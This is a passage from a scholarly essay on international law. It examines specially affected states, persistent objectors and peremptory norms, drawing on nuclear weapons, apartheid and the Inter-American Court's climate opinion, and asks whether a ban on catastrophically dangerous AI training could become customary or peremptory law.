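Members of the International Law Commission disagreed about specially affected states. The special rapporteur, Michael Wood, first proposed mentioning them in the text of the conclusions on custom. He then moved the mention to the commentary, and the United States protested. Dire Tladi, a South African member, doubted that the category could be limited even in the case that produced it. He pointed out that even landlocked states have a stake in the continental shelf, because each time a coastal state extends its shelf, the international seabed that belongs to everyone shrinks. Another member heard Tladi's argument and still did not find the concept particularly problematic, according to a United Nations summary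 record.

The 2018 commentary kept the doctrine but rejected the American reading of it. It defines specially affected states as those "particularly involved in the relevant activity" or most likely to be concerned with the rule, and adds that the term "should not be taken to refer to the relative power of States". The International Law Association had taken much the same position in 2000, holding that major powers have no automatic role in making custom, though their interests are so wide that a rule will often affect them specially. It gave the example of distant-water fishing, where some of the most active countries are not major powers.

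This is the better view of the law. The American position is right that experience produces practice, but a country that has been invaded once has as much at stake in the law of war as one that has fought ten campaigns abroad.

### States that would suffer the harm

The Commission's definition can include states that are potential victims. In its own example of foreign investment, it would consult the practice of the countries that receive the money as well as those that send it. Judge de Castro had reasoned similarly in a 1974 fisheries case, treating Iceland as specially affected because its economy depended almost entirely on fish.

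Governments have begun to build on this. *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation* (Sulaiman, 2025) describes how the African Union told the ICJ, in proceedings over Britain's possession of the Chagos Archipelago, that former colonies were specially affected by the law of decolonisation. Pakistan used the same reasoning in the court's climate change case, arguing that the doctrine was not reserved for powerful states. In Sulaiman's view, a doctrine that served the strong is becoming one that weaker states can use. The evidence for this is still thin. The ICJ did not take up Pakistan's argument about custom in its climate opinion, and it mentioned specially affected states only when discussing the remedies available to them after a breach.

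If potential victims also count as specially affected, a danger that threatens every country makes every country specially affected, and the category no longer singles anyone out. The states that engage in the dangerous activity then lose any claim to a special veto, but their conduct still counts as practice against the rule. The potential victims have little practice supporting the rule, because if a country has never been able to build a weapon, the fact that it has not built one does not show that it thinks the law forbids it.

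### Nuclear weapons

This problem came before the ICJ when the UN General Assembly asked it whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. The United States argued that custom could not form over the objection of the nuclear-weapon states, whose interests were the most specially affected. The United Kingdom also counted countries with nuclear weapons stationed on their territory as specially affected, which increased the number of states on its side.

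States that favoured a ban on using nuclear weapons pointed to General Assembly resolutions since 1961 that declared their use illegal, and to the fact that nobody had used one since 1945. In its 1996 advisory opinion the ICJ found neither sufficient. Many states had voted against the resolutions or abstained, so the resolutions expressed deep concern but did not establish a shared belief about the law. States also disagreed profoundly about what the decades of non-use meant. The nuclear powers said they had held back because the occasion had not arisen, and they openly reserved the right to use the weapons. The ICJ concluded that the emergence of a specific customary ban was "hampered by the continuing tensions" between an emerging legal belief and the "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence".

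The opinion never mentions specially affected states. Heller considers whether its sentence about deterrence refers to them indirectly, since only nuclear powers can practise nuclear deterrence, but thinks the sentence's meaning is impossible to establish. Even if the sentence does refer to them, it would not settle which states qualify as specially affected or whether the nuclear powers' opposition always prevents a customary rule from forming. Judges Weeramantry and Shahabuddeen addressed the doctrine in their dissents. Shahabuddeen wrote that for a weapon that could destroy all states, the test turns "not on the ownership of the weapon, but on the consequences", so all states are equally affected. Judge Shi, who voted with the majority, warned against giving undue weight to the states that relied on deterrence, because they were a small part of a community of legally equal states.

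Shahabuddeen's argument is hard to answer on the question of whose interests are at stake, but the ICJ did not need to give the nuclear powers a veto to reach its result. The ban failed the ordinary requirements of general practice and legal belief, because a group of states had built their defence on a practice, defended its legality and kept it up for decades, and their allies relied on it. The ICJ still held that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the rules that protect civilians and combatants in war, though it could not decide whether their use would be unlawful for a state whose survival was in danger.

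In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession as well as use. It entered into force in 2021. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has joined the treaty since. On the day it was adopted, the United States, the United Kingdom and France announced that they never intended to become parties and would reject any claim that it reflected or contributed to customary law. In 2018 they took the same position jointly with Russia and China, the other two nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

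That statement protects them both as evidence that no general ban has formed and as an early objection if one ever does. The treaty's supporters can reply that each new ratification adds to the evidence of legal belief. But almost all of those supporters had already given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the new treaty has changed their statements much more than their conduct.

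### What states have said and done about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. If states proposed a customary ban on training such models above a danger threshold, the United States and China would be specially affected on any definition, because their companies build most of them. Britain, France and a few others also have significant developers. Taiwan and the Netherlands are not great powers, but under the doctrine their practice would matter greatly to a rule about supplying the hardware, because Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them.

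In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They agreed to cooperate on research and safety testing but not to any limit on training, and nothing in the text suggests they thought international law already imposed one.

American policy has since moved away from international limits. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to report very large training runs to the government but did not forbid them, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The next month the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts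 by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, which hinders training abroad, but it has defended the restrictions on national security grounds and has not argued that the training is unlawful.

China has been much more supportive of international governance. In July 2025 it published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. But its domestic rules do not point toward a ban on training. The measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 regulate services offered to the Chinese public and exempt systems that a company develops without offering them to the public, so a developer can train a model of any size before the measures apply to it.

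The European Union has gone further than either. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses a systemic risk, and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The developer may still train and sell the model. The International Law Commission regards national legislation as good evidence of legal belief mainly when the legislature indicates that international law requires it, but the EU adopted the Act to regulate its own market.

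Most UN members have no frontier developers, and their views appear mainly in General Assembly resolutions. The Assembly came closest to setting a limit in March 2024, when it adopted without a vote a US-drafted resolution calling on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. The resolution excludes military AI, and it concerns how states use a system, not whether anyone may train it. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual intergovernmental dialogue, which may one day produce proposals for limits.

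The absence of votes against these resolutions does not make them law. Bellinger and Haynes pointed out, in discussing the law of war, that governments often join a consensus for reasons unrelated to what they believe the law to be. These resolutions also provide little evidence of such beliefs, because they contain no statement that dangerous training is unlawful. The evidence is weaker than it was for nuclear weapons in 1996, when the General Assembly had at least been declaring their use illegal for thirty-five years.

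None of this is practice accepted as law. The states best able to cross a danger threshold have not recognised a legal duty to stay below it, and other states have not claimed that one exists. Sulaiman urges countries of the Global South to write AI laws suited to their own conditions instead of copying Western models, partly so that their practice will count when custom forms. Their practice would count for more if they also said they considered certain training contrary to international law, and protested when another state allowed it.

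In the test case, a treaty among 150 states would show that many governments wanted a ban. If they also treated training by non-parties as unlawful, that would begin to show that they believed the ban bound every state. The fact that the parties didn't train such models themselves would be weaker evidence, because most of them couldn't do so anyway. A plain prohibition could become a general rule more easily than one with a threshold that a committee revises every year and from which parties may exempt themselves. The International Court of Justice counted similar features against the equidistance rule in 1969.

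If the holdout were a leading AI power whose companies openly kept training above the threshold, the ban would probably not become custom. Under Heller's majority test, one refusal would not be decisive if all the other AI-capable states joined. But only a handful of states train models at this scale, and it would be difficult to call the practice virtually uniform if one of the largest of them continued.

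The small state with one large data centre could not block the rule. If both leading AI powers joined the treaty and treated the ban as binding on everyone, custom could form without the small state's participation, and it would have to rely on persistent objection to stay exempt. If a leading AI power stayed out and prevented the rule from forming, the small state would also be free of it, even if it had never objected.

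## Peremptory norms, from which no state may opt out

A state that objects early and consistently can exempt itself from an ordinary customary rule, but not from a peremptory norm. Peremptory norms (*jus cogens*) are rules that the international community of states as a whole accepts as permitting no exception. Examples include the bans on genocide, slavery and torture.

Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines peremptory norms. States cannot agree among themselves to set such a norm aside, and only a later norm of the same character can modify it. A treaty is void if it conflicted with a peremptory norm when the parties concluded it. Under Article 64, an existing treaty becomes void and terminates if it conflicts with a peremptory norm that emerges later. France cast the only vote against the Convention in 1969, largely because of these provisions, and has never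 joined it.

Neither article lists the peremptory norms or mentions states that object to them. The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) covers both in 23 conclusions, with commentaries. The conclusions are guidance and do not bind states. The UN General Assembly (2023) took note of them and of governments' comments, some of which were sharply critical.

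### How to identify one

The Commission's test requires that the norm belong to general international law, which applies to all states, and that the international community of states as a whole accept that nobody may derogate from it. Customary law is the usual basis for such norms. The Commission says a treaty provision may also serve, but it found little practice to support this.

For a norm to be peremptory, states must accept that they cannot agree among themselves to depart from it. This goes beyond *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires a practice. A government may believe that custom requires it to respect the immunity of foreign diplomats and also that two states could agree to narrower immunities between themselves.

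The International Law Commission's 1966 draft of Article 53 did not mention acceptance by states. Governments added this requirement at the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention. The chair of the drafting committee explained that the words "as a whole" did not require every state to agree, and that a very large majority would be enough. The Commission's 2022 conclusions call for "a very large and representative majority". A simple majority is too small, and support must also extend across regions, legal systems and cultures. The views of campaign groups and other private bodies may provide context but do not count as acceptance.

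The evidence is the same kind that lawyers use to prove opinio juris, such as official statements, national laws, court judgments, treaties and votes on resolutions. According to the Commission, it must show that states think the rule permits no derogation, not merely that it is law. Courts have been less strict. When the ICJ held in 2012 that the ban on torture was peremptory, it cited human rights treaties, the laws of almost all states and governments' regular denunciations of torture. Most of this evidence shows that torture is illegal, but only indirectly shows that no exception is possible. An American appeals court, by contrast, refused to find a peremptory ban on the death penalty, noting that only 61 countries, about 32 per cent, had completely abolished it.

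An annex to the conclusions lists eight norms:

- the prohibition of aggression
- the prohibition of genocide
- the prohibition of crimes against humanity
- the basic rules of international humanitarian law
- the prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid
- the prohibition of slavery
- the prohibition of torture
- the right of self-determination

The Commission did not apply its own two-part test to any of the norms on its list. It collected norms that it had called peremptory in earlier work, and added that the list was not exhaustive. The list is a good guide to what lawyers generally regard as peremptory, but it does not show that the test works. Armenia's representative argued that the listed norms would have failed the test when they first emerged, and that courts had taken the lead in recognising them, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Tackle Identification,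 Application of Peremptory Norms-Jus Cogens Concept*, a summary of an October 2022 debate in the General Assembly's legal committee.

### The legal effects

A treaty that conflicts with an existing peremptory norm is void, including any harmless clauses. If the norm emerges later, the treaty was valid until then, and the clauses that do not conflict with the norm may survive if they can operate separately and the parties would have agreed to them without the rest.

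Courts have rarely had to apply these rules. The International Law Commission says this is because states do not generally make such treaties. One of its few examples is the *Aloeboetoe* case, in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered an old agreement between the Netherlands and the Saramaka, a community in Suriname. The Saramaka had promised to capture escaped slaves and return them to slavery. The court said that if the agreement was a treaty, it was void.

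A customary rule that conflicts with a peremptory norm does not come into existence, even if states follow the practice and believe it lawful. An older customary rule ceases to exist to the extent that it conflicts with a new peremptory norm. The Commission applies the same approach to a state's unilateral promises and to the decisions of international organisations, including those of the UN Security Council. The United Kingdom objected that there was too little practice to show that a state could disobey a binding Security Council resolution on this ground.

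Conclusion 14 also states that the persistent objector rule does not apply to peremptory norms. A state that has validly exempted itself from a customary rule therefore loses the exemption if the rule becomes peremptory, even if it keeps objecting. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights took this position in the *Domingues* case. It rejected the United States' claim to be a persistent objector, and also held that the ban on executing juvenile offenders was peremptory and bound states "irrespective of protest, recognition or acquiescence".

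A state that breaches a peremptory norm cannot rely on excuses that the law otherwise allows, such as necessity. Any other state may complain of the breach, because states owe the duty to the international community as a whole.

### Dissent before and after the norm forms

If states make a norm peremptory by accepting it, it seems odd that the norm should bind a state that never accepted it. In *The International Law Commission's Draft Conclusions on Peremptory Norms*, Tladi, who was the Commission's rapporteur on the subject, counts the creation of obligations without consent among effects that are "nothing short of revolutionary".

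The United Kingdom and Cyprus seemed to take opposite sides in the 2022 debate. According to the United Nations summary, the British representative said that persistent objections to an emerging customary rule, particularly from the states it specifically affects, are relevant to whether the international community has accepted the rule as peremptory. The representative of Cyprus argued that no state could escape a peremptory norm by objecting to it, because such norms rank above other rules.

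These statements are compatible. The United Kingdom was discussing whether a norm becomes peremptory, and Cyprus was discussing what follows once it has. The International Law Commission accepts both points. Objections from one or a few states do not stop a customary rule from forming or from later becoming peremptory. If it does become peremptory, those states lose their exemptions. Objections from several states may leave the customary rule intact but prevent it from becoming peremptory, by showing that the international community as a whole does not accept it as such.

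There is still disagreement about whose dissent matters most. The British statement gives extra weight to the states that a rule specifically affects. The Commission's commentary explains "representative" by reference to regions, legal systems and cultures, and does not mention specially affected states. On the British approach, a few specially affected states might keep a rule from becoming peremptory even though nearly all the others supported it. That would be hard to defend for a norm meant to restrain those same states, as the ban on apartheid was.

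Two other governments objected to majority acceptance itself. Morocco argued that the majority test departs from unanimity and distorts Article 53, but that reading is weak given what the chair of the drafting committee told the conference. Russia said that a state's international obligations cannot arise against its will. That principle would also free new states from customary rules that predate them, but under current law those rules bind new states.

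A better explanation of how an objector can lose its exemption is that the persistent objector rule is itself part of general customary law, so the states that accept it can collectively decide how far it extends. They have allowed exemptions from ordinary rules but not from peremptory norms. In the same debates, many governments, including South Africa in 2016, said that objection to peremptory norms was impossible. This explains the legal mechanism, but not why a dissenting state should have to accept what the others decided.

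### South Africa and apartheid

Apartheid South Africa is the usual example of a state bound by a peremptory norm that it rejected. From 1948 its government imposed racial segregation by law. It told the UN that its treatment of its own population was a domestic matter, outside the organisation's authority.

In 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa at the ICJ over its administration of South West Africa, now Namibia. They argued that international law contained a norm against racial discrimination, which South Africa denied. In 1966 the court dismissed the case without deciding the point, because it held that the applicants had no legal right to raise it. Judge Kotaro Tanaka of Japan dissented. He thought the norm bound South Africa because a few objecting states could not veto a customary rule, and because general principles of law bind even states that deny them.

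The ICJ came closer to Tanaka's position in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, where it described the enforcement of racial distinctions there as a flagrant violation of the purposes and principles of the UN Charter. In 1973 the General Assembly voted 91 to 4, with 26 abstentions, to adopt a convention making apartheid an international crime. South Africa voted against it, as did the United Kingdom and the United States, which condemned apartheid but objected to the convention's criminal provisions.

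South Africa was a founding member of the UN and had accepted its Charter, which commits members to promote human rights without distinction of race. Voluntarists, who think states are bound only by their own will, can therefore say that South Africa was bound by its own agreement. This makes the example weaker evidence that a norm can bind a state that has consented to nothing relevant. But South Africa had not consented to other states' reading of the Charter, and those states did not treat its decades of opposition as exempting it from the customary ban.

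### Why the norm binds a dissenter

The explanation closest to the text of Article 53 is that the community of states has authority to make peremptory norms and can use it without unanimity. This explanation allows people to identify the norms from public evidence, and it shows why early dissent can matter. It also has a practical advantage, since a unanimity rule would have let South Africa veto the ban on apartheid.

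But this explanation makes South Africa's duty depend on a date. The ban became peremptory only when a very large and representative majority of states treated it as such, perhaps in the 1970s. Before then, on this account, a South African government that had objected properly might have been free of the customary ban and subject only to the Charter. The explanation also doesn't limit what a peremptory norm can cover. If nearly all states declared a technical rule about ships' lights peremptory, it would bind objectors as firmly as the ban on slavery does.

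Natural law, the idea that some legal duties follow from morality rather than from anyone's decision, avoids both problems. In a 1937 article, *Forbidden Treaties in International Law*, the Austrian jurist Alfred Verdross argued that a treaty is void if it prevents a state from carrying out its basic moral tasks, for example by obliging it to close its hospitals or schools. On this view, apartheid was unlawful in 1948, whatever governments then thought. Verdross was writing about treaties, but his argument also applies to objectors, because a state that cannot escape a moral duty by agreement cannot escape it by protest either. Armenia took a similar position in 2022, when it told the legal committee that peremptory norms were based on moral law, not state practice.

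Haque (2022), in *Peremptory Norms and Fundamental Values*, offers a version that does not depend on natural law, in which peremptory norms are a human creation whose function is to reflect and protect the international community's fundamental values. The ban on derogation follows from that function rather than defining the norms. This explains why the annex lists the bans on slavery and torture but no rule about ships' lights. The theory is less successful against a determined dissenter. If the community's values are those most states hold, South Africa can still ask why it must live by them. If they are values states ought to hold, the theory needs the moral argument that natural lawyers make.

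Appeals to values also raise the problem of who decides. A minority of the Commission's members opposed any reference to fundamental values, partly because Article 53 does not mention them. Tladi recalls that they objected so strongly that the drafting committee could not adopt the text in the year he proposed it. The final conclusions mention these values but do not make them a criterion for identifying peremptory norms. Courts may go further. In its 2025 climate opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised a peremptory ban on causing irreversible environmental damage.

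In *A Fiduciary Theory of Jus Cogens* (2009), Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent compare a state to a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee or guardian who holds power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Parents have duties to their child even though the child never agreed to their authority. Similarly, a state governs people who mostly never agreed to its rule, and may do so only if it respects them as free and equal persons. In their view, peremptory norms are the minimum conditions of that authority. A state cannot claim a sovereign right to enslave or torture people, because its sovereignty depends on not doing so.

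The fiduciary theory is the most convincing answer to apartheid South Africa. The government defended itself by claiming a sovereign right to manage its own population, but under this theory sovereignty does not include a right to subjugate most of that population. It therefore does not matter that South Africa refused to accept the norm, or when other states accepted it.

Criddle and Fox-Decent's theory offers a justification for peremptory norms, but no court could find a norm peremptory under the Commission's test just because the theory supports it. The theory also fits some of the eight listed norms better than others. Aggression, for example, mainly harms people in another country, whom the aggressor does not govern. Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that a state must respect foreigners' equal claim to security, and in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016) they describe states as trustees for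 humanity as well as for their own people. This extension is more contestable, because a government that refuses a rule about a danger to the rest of the world may sincerely believe that it is serving its own population well. Apartheid South Africa could not plausibly say that of most of the people it ruled.

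## Could a ban on catastrophically dangerous AI become peremptory?

None of the eight peremptory norms on the International Law Commission's list concerns a dangerous technology. The closest precedent for a peremptory ban on catastrophically dangerous AI is a 2025 opinion by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which became the first international court to declare that a peremptory norm forbids irreversible damage to the climate and the global environment.

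### The Inter-American Court's climate opinion

Chile and Colombia asked the court in January 2023 what human rights law requires of states in the climate emergency. The court adopted its answer, Advisory Opinion 32/25, on 29 May 2025 and released it on 3 July. More than 600 participants had sent written observations, according to the court's press release, *Tras el proceso más participativo en su historia* (2025).

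The norm forbids human conduct that could irreversibly upset the balance of the ecosystem that life depends on. David Boyd, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and the environment, lists the court's examples in Verfassungsblog's *The Right to a Healthy Environment as a Catalyst* (2025). They include large-scale clearing of primary forests, large-scale radioactive contamination, and disruption of the carbon cycle through extreme climate change.

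In Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis*, Markus Gehring, a professor of international law, traces the court's reasoning. The court started from the claim that states had reached a consensus on existential risks and on the human activities that cause them. It then argued from dependence that preserving the ecosystem is a precondition for every human right, because nobody can enjoy the rights to life, health or bodily integrity on a planet that no longer supports life. It also argued from necessity that states could not otherwise fulfil their existing human rights duties. Finally, it relied on effectiveness, the principle that courts should interpret rights and duties so that they achieve their purpose. A ban that states could set aside by treaty would not protect anyone, so the ban had to be absolute. The court added that this conclusion contradicted no existing law.

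*When climate reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* (Cardoso Campos, 2025) reports that four of the seven judges supported this part of the opinion. The court's president, Nancy Hernandez López, dissented from it, as did Humberto Sierra Porto and Patricia Pérez Goldberg.

Hernandez López (2025), in *Voto de la Jueza Nancy Hernandez López*, shared the majority's concern about the danger but denied that states had accepted a ban without exceptions. She pointed out that even the Paris Agreement, which nearly every state has joined, leaves governments wide discretion. She also thought the majority had confused peremptory norms with duties owed to the international community as a whole. Every peremptory norm creates such duties, but many of these duties are not peremptory, including, in her view, the duty to prevent irreversible environmental damage. In Verfassungsblog's *Climate Change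 and the Environment at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* (2026), she described the court's finding as an invitation to debate the question.

Pérez Goldberg argued that the principle of effectiveness helps a court interpret existing rights but cannot raise a rule to the top of the legal hierarchy. She also noted that in *La Oroya*, a November 2023 judgment about pollution from a metal smelter in Peru, the court had said only that states needed to progressively recognise such a ban as peremptory. She could not see what governments had done in the following eighteen months to complete that process.

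The judges' own views explain the change better. Cerqueira's *Rethinking Law in Times of Climate Tragedy (Part 3)* notes that three judges had already written in *La Oroya* that states recognised the ban as peremptory. All three were in the majority in 2025, when they needed only one more vote to form it.

### Acceptance by states

The International Law Commission's test depends on acceptance by states, but the Inter-American Court mostly inferred what the law must be from what human rights require. Gehring supports the result but concedes that the court did not follow the Commission's method. He also reports that several states told the ICJ in its climate proceedings that climate norms were not peremptory, while others, including Burkina Faso, Panama and Ghana, argued or suggested that some were. He thinks the geographical spread of these supporters points to growing acceptance, and that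 courts should interpret the acceptance requirement more dynamically when human life on Earth is at stake.

Gehring names nine states, from several regions, whose submissions lent some support to the idea. That is far short of the very large majority of states that the Commission requires. A more dynamic interpretation would also relax the test where evidence of acceptance is missing.

The argument from dependence also has a gap. People need food to live, but that does not make every rule that protects harvests peremptory. Cerqueira argues that the recognised peremptory norms forbid particular acts, such as torture and slavery, and do not extend to everything on which the victims' rights depend. In 2006 the same court declared that states had a peremptory duty to investigate crimes against humanity, but it has avoided repeating the claim in recent judgments. Cerqueira thinks the climate finding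 may become similarly isolated. In its climate opinion, issued a few weeks after that finding, the ICJ did not call any climate duty peremptory.

Advisory opinions do not formally bind states, as Opinio Juris' *Finally, Some Clarification on the Legal Effects of Advisory Opinions* (2025) explains. The Inter-American opinion therefore did not settle the question even in the Americas, but it gave advocates an argument they could adapt to other threats to human survival.

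### The argument applied to AI

An advocate of a peremptory AI ban could reason as follows:

1. Some AI development risks human extinction.
2. Preventing human extinction protects a fundamental value of the international community.
3. Norms that protect such values are peremptory.
4. Therefore the ban on that AI development is peremptory.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) supports the claim about extinction with a 2022 survey of AI researchers. Over a third of respondents thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But the paper accepts that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. A government could object that the law should not ban an activity because of a danger whose existence experts dispute.

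Druzin and colleagues reply with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. They regard it as a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment. This is contested, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. Even so, precaution is a good answer to the claim that states should wait for proof. It supports the duty to regulate AI that they argue for, but it does not show that states must ban it.

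Hardly any government would deny that human survival is a fundamental value, but some could deny that a ban serves it, because advanced AI might cure diseases or help prevent other catastrophes. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has similarly criticised the precautionary principle because it seems to forbid both action and inaction when both carry risks. Advocates of a ban can reply that the losses are unequal. If states delay a useful technology by ten years, some people will die waiting for its benefits, but later generations will still have them, whereas extinction would leave no later generations. This reply is persuasive for a narrow ban on the most dangerous systems, but less so for a broad ban that also covers systems whose danger is doubtful.

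The claim that norms protecting fundamental values are peremptory is the weakest part of the argument, because the Commission does not identify peremptory norms by the values they protect. Many rules protect equally basic values without being peremptory. Pérez Goldberg's example is the death penalty, which no peremptory norm forbids even though life is at stake. An advocate could answer that human survival is a special case, because every other norm depends on people being alive to follow it. That is an excellent reason for states to accept a ban as peremptory, but it does not show that they have done so.

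Someone who accepts all three premises can still reject the conclusion, because it holds only if a norm banning this development already exists. States might instead prevent extinction through licensing, inspections or limits on chip sales. The Inter-American Court's argument from necessity suggests the reply that if nothing short of a ban would work, a duty to prevent extinction is in effect a duty to ban. But governments and researchers disagree about whether a ban is the only measure that would work.

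### The Commission's criteria today

An AI ban fails the Commission's first requirement because it is not part of general international law. No worldwide treaty forbids dangerous AI training, and states do not treat such training as contrary to custom. The Commission also accepts that general principles of law can be the basis of a peremptory norm, so a ban could start from the precautionary principle. But that principle requires states to be careful without specifying any training they must forbid.

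The ban also lacks acceptance by the international community of states as a whole. States do not currently claim that it exists even as an ordinary rule.

States also do not accept that such a ban would permit no derogation. Suppose two leading AI powers agreed to let each other's companies train models above the danger threshold. Other governments might call the agreement reckless, but nothing in their conduct so far suggests that they would consider it void.

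A peremptory ban with a numerical threshold would be hard to update, because only a later peremptory norm can modify an existing one. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, so a limit that is safe this year may be too high a few years later. States could solve this problem by making only a general rule peremptory, such as a ban on building AI systems that their developers cannot control and that could kill most of humanity. Ordinary treaties could then set and revise the threshold. The other requirements for peremptory status depend on what governments say and do, so better drafting would not meet them.

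### Banning a risk

Existing peremptory norms forbid acts that people can usually recognise. Lawyers argue over whether a particular interrogation method is torture, but people can identify a slave market without estimating a probability. An AI ban would forbid creating a risk whose size experts dispute, and a training run may look the same whether the resulting model is harmless or catastrophic.

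Hernandez López raised a similar objection to the climate ban. Environmental law requires governments to take reasonable care. They assess a project's likely effects and may allow some damage for a legitimate purpose. The ban on torture allows no such balancing. If an AI ban applied only to risks that were too high, somebody would have to decide how much risk was acceptable, and the rule would look more like environmental law than like the ban on torture.

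The Inter-American Court handled uncertainty by asking what a state should have known. According to *The Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the Climate Emergency*, a summary by CEJIL, a human rights group that helped to promote the opinion, no state may justify a decision if it knows, or ought to know from the available science, that irreversible harm could follow. The court could apply this standard to the climate because it had the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which it treated as the most reliable scientific source. Governments have no comparable body of agreed findings on extinction risk from AI, so a state that rejected a ban could say in good faith that it had no reason to think its companies' AI training was that dangerous. The UN's new scientific panel on AI might eventually make that defence harder.

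States could instead define the forbidden act by something inspectors can measure, such as training with more than a set amount of computing power without international approval. Breaches would be easy to identify. But a company that went one per cent over the limit and produced a harmless model would have violated a norm of the same rank as the ban on genocide, which most governments would probably find absurd. Deliberately building AI to exterminate people is a recognisable and grave act, but a ban on it would not cover accidental loss of control of a system, one of the main dangers that Druzin and colleagues describe.

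A general ban on building uncontrollable systems would cover accidents without treating a small technical breach as a grave crime. It would be much easier to defend as a peremptory norm if scientists agreed on a test of whether developers could control a system.

### The example of nuclear weapons

Governments have known since 1945 what nuclear weapons can do, and the weapons' effects are far less disputed than the risk from AI. Yet possessing them never became peremptorily unlawful. In 1996 the ICJ could not find even an ordinary customary rule that specifically banned their use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five of its parties as nuclear-weapon states. A peremptory ban on possession would void that part of the treaty, but the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. A threat to everybody was not enough to produce a peremptory ban while powerful states and their allies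 believed the weapons protected them.

Supporters of an AI ban expect governments to see superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, differently from nuclear weapons, which can deter an enemy for decades without being fired. In their view, a superintelligence that nobody could control would kill the people who built it along with everyone else. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for such a ban, argues that no country that understood the threat would refuse to join.

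This difference matters only if governments agree about the danger. If they do, they have strong reasons to join a treaty, and there may be no state left to bind without its consent. A government that refuses to join will probably believe that its companies can control what they build, and it may consider powerful AI as useful as a nuclear deterrent.

### How such a norm could form

The most plausible route begins with a treaty in which most states, including the leading AI powers, agree to ban a narrow class of AI systems. They would then have to treat the ban as binding on everyone, for example by protesting whenever a non-party trained such a system and stating that international law forbade it. With enough consistent practice, the ban could become customary international law. At that stage a persistent objector would still be exempt, and two states could still agree to set the rule aside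 between themselves.

To make the ban peremptory, states would also have to reject exceptions to it. They could declare void any agreement to permit the forbidden training, and refuse to recognise an objector's exemption. A treaty clause forbidding reservations would be weaker evidence of peremptory status, because many ordinary treaties contain one. An international court or the International Law Commission might eventually confirm that the ban had become peremptory.

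The case of apartheid suggests how long a peremptory norm can take to form. South Africa introduced apartheid in 1948, and the General Assembly adopted the convention making it an international crime about twenty-five years later. A serious AI accident could persuade governments to move faster, but a norm meant to prevent extinction would be of little use if states accepted it only after losing control of an AI system.

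A regional court might try to speed up the process by announcing the norm early, as the Inter-American Court did for the climate. Its opinion would not bind an AI power on another continent. The opinion might encourage governments to support the norm, but it could also provoke some to reject it explicitly, and those rejections would count as evidence against its acceptance.

In the test case, the 150 parties make up about 78 per cent of the UN's 193 members. If they came from every region and included the leading AI powers, they could plausibly make the ban peremptory over the objection of a small state with one large data centre. A peremptory ban would bind that state no matter how long it had objected.

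A leading AI power would have no formal veto either, but it would be much harder to bind in this way. Other non-parties might share its view, and some parties that depend on its technology might hesitate to say that no state could ever be exempt. By the 1970s few governments would defend apartheid, even among those that voted against the Apartheid Convention. An AI power that could cite medical and economic benefits would probably find more support.

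### Deriving a ban from existing norms

Advocates of a ban could avoid this long process if an existing peremptory norm already forbade catastrophically dangerous AI. The ban on genocide is the most obvious candidate, but under the 1948 Genocide Convention, genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. A government that used AI to exterminate such a group would commit genocide, so condemning it would require no new norm. A company that lost control of its AI system would not have that intent, even if everybody died. States also have a duty to prevent genocide, but that duty concerns the risk that somebody will commit it, so it does not cover accidents.

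The ban on crimes against humanity is similarly limited, because it applies only to attacks directed against civilians. The basic rules of humanitarian law restrict how armies may use AI in war, but not how a company trains a model in peacetime.

The right of self-determination does not depend on anyone's intent. Gehring reports that Vanuatu and other Melanesian countries suggested in the ICJ's climate case that a healthy environment is essential to self-determination, and that the right to one may therefore be peremptory. An advocate could make the same argument for protection from an AI system that might leave no people able to govern itself. But the peremptory status of self-determination does not extend to everything that self-determination requires.

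The right to life is a better basis for a legal duty, though not for a peremptory ban. Druzin and colleagues argue that it obliges states to take active steps against threats to human existence from AI, which would include accidents. The right is not on the International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms, but it is in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified and China has only signed. An argument against the United States could therefore rest on a treaty it has accepted rather than on a peremptory norm.

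## Obligations owed to the international community as a whole

Every peremptory norm creates a duty that each state owes to the international community as a whole. Lawyers call such a duty an obligation *erga omnes*, Latin for "towards all". If a state breaches it, any other state may complain, even one the breach has not harmed.

An obligation erga omnes is owed to the international community as a whole, so any state may complain of a breach. The term does not settle which states are bound, although its name suggests that all are, and people sometimes use it that way. Suppose a leading AI power is free of a ban on dangerous training because it never joined the treaty and validly objected to the custom. Other states could not enforce the ban against it by calling the ban an obligation erga omnes, because the AI power would still have no duty to comply.

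### The *Barcelona Traction* judgment

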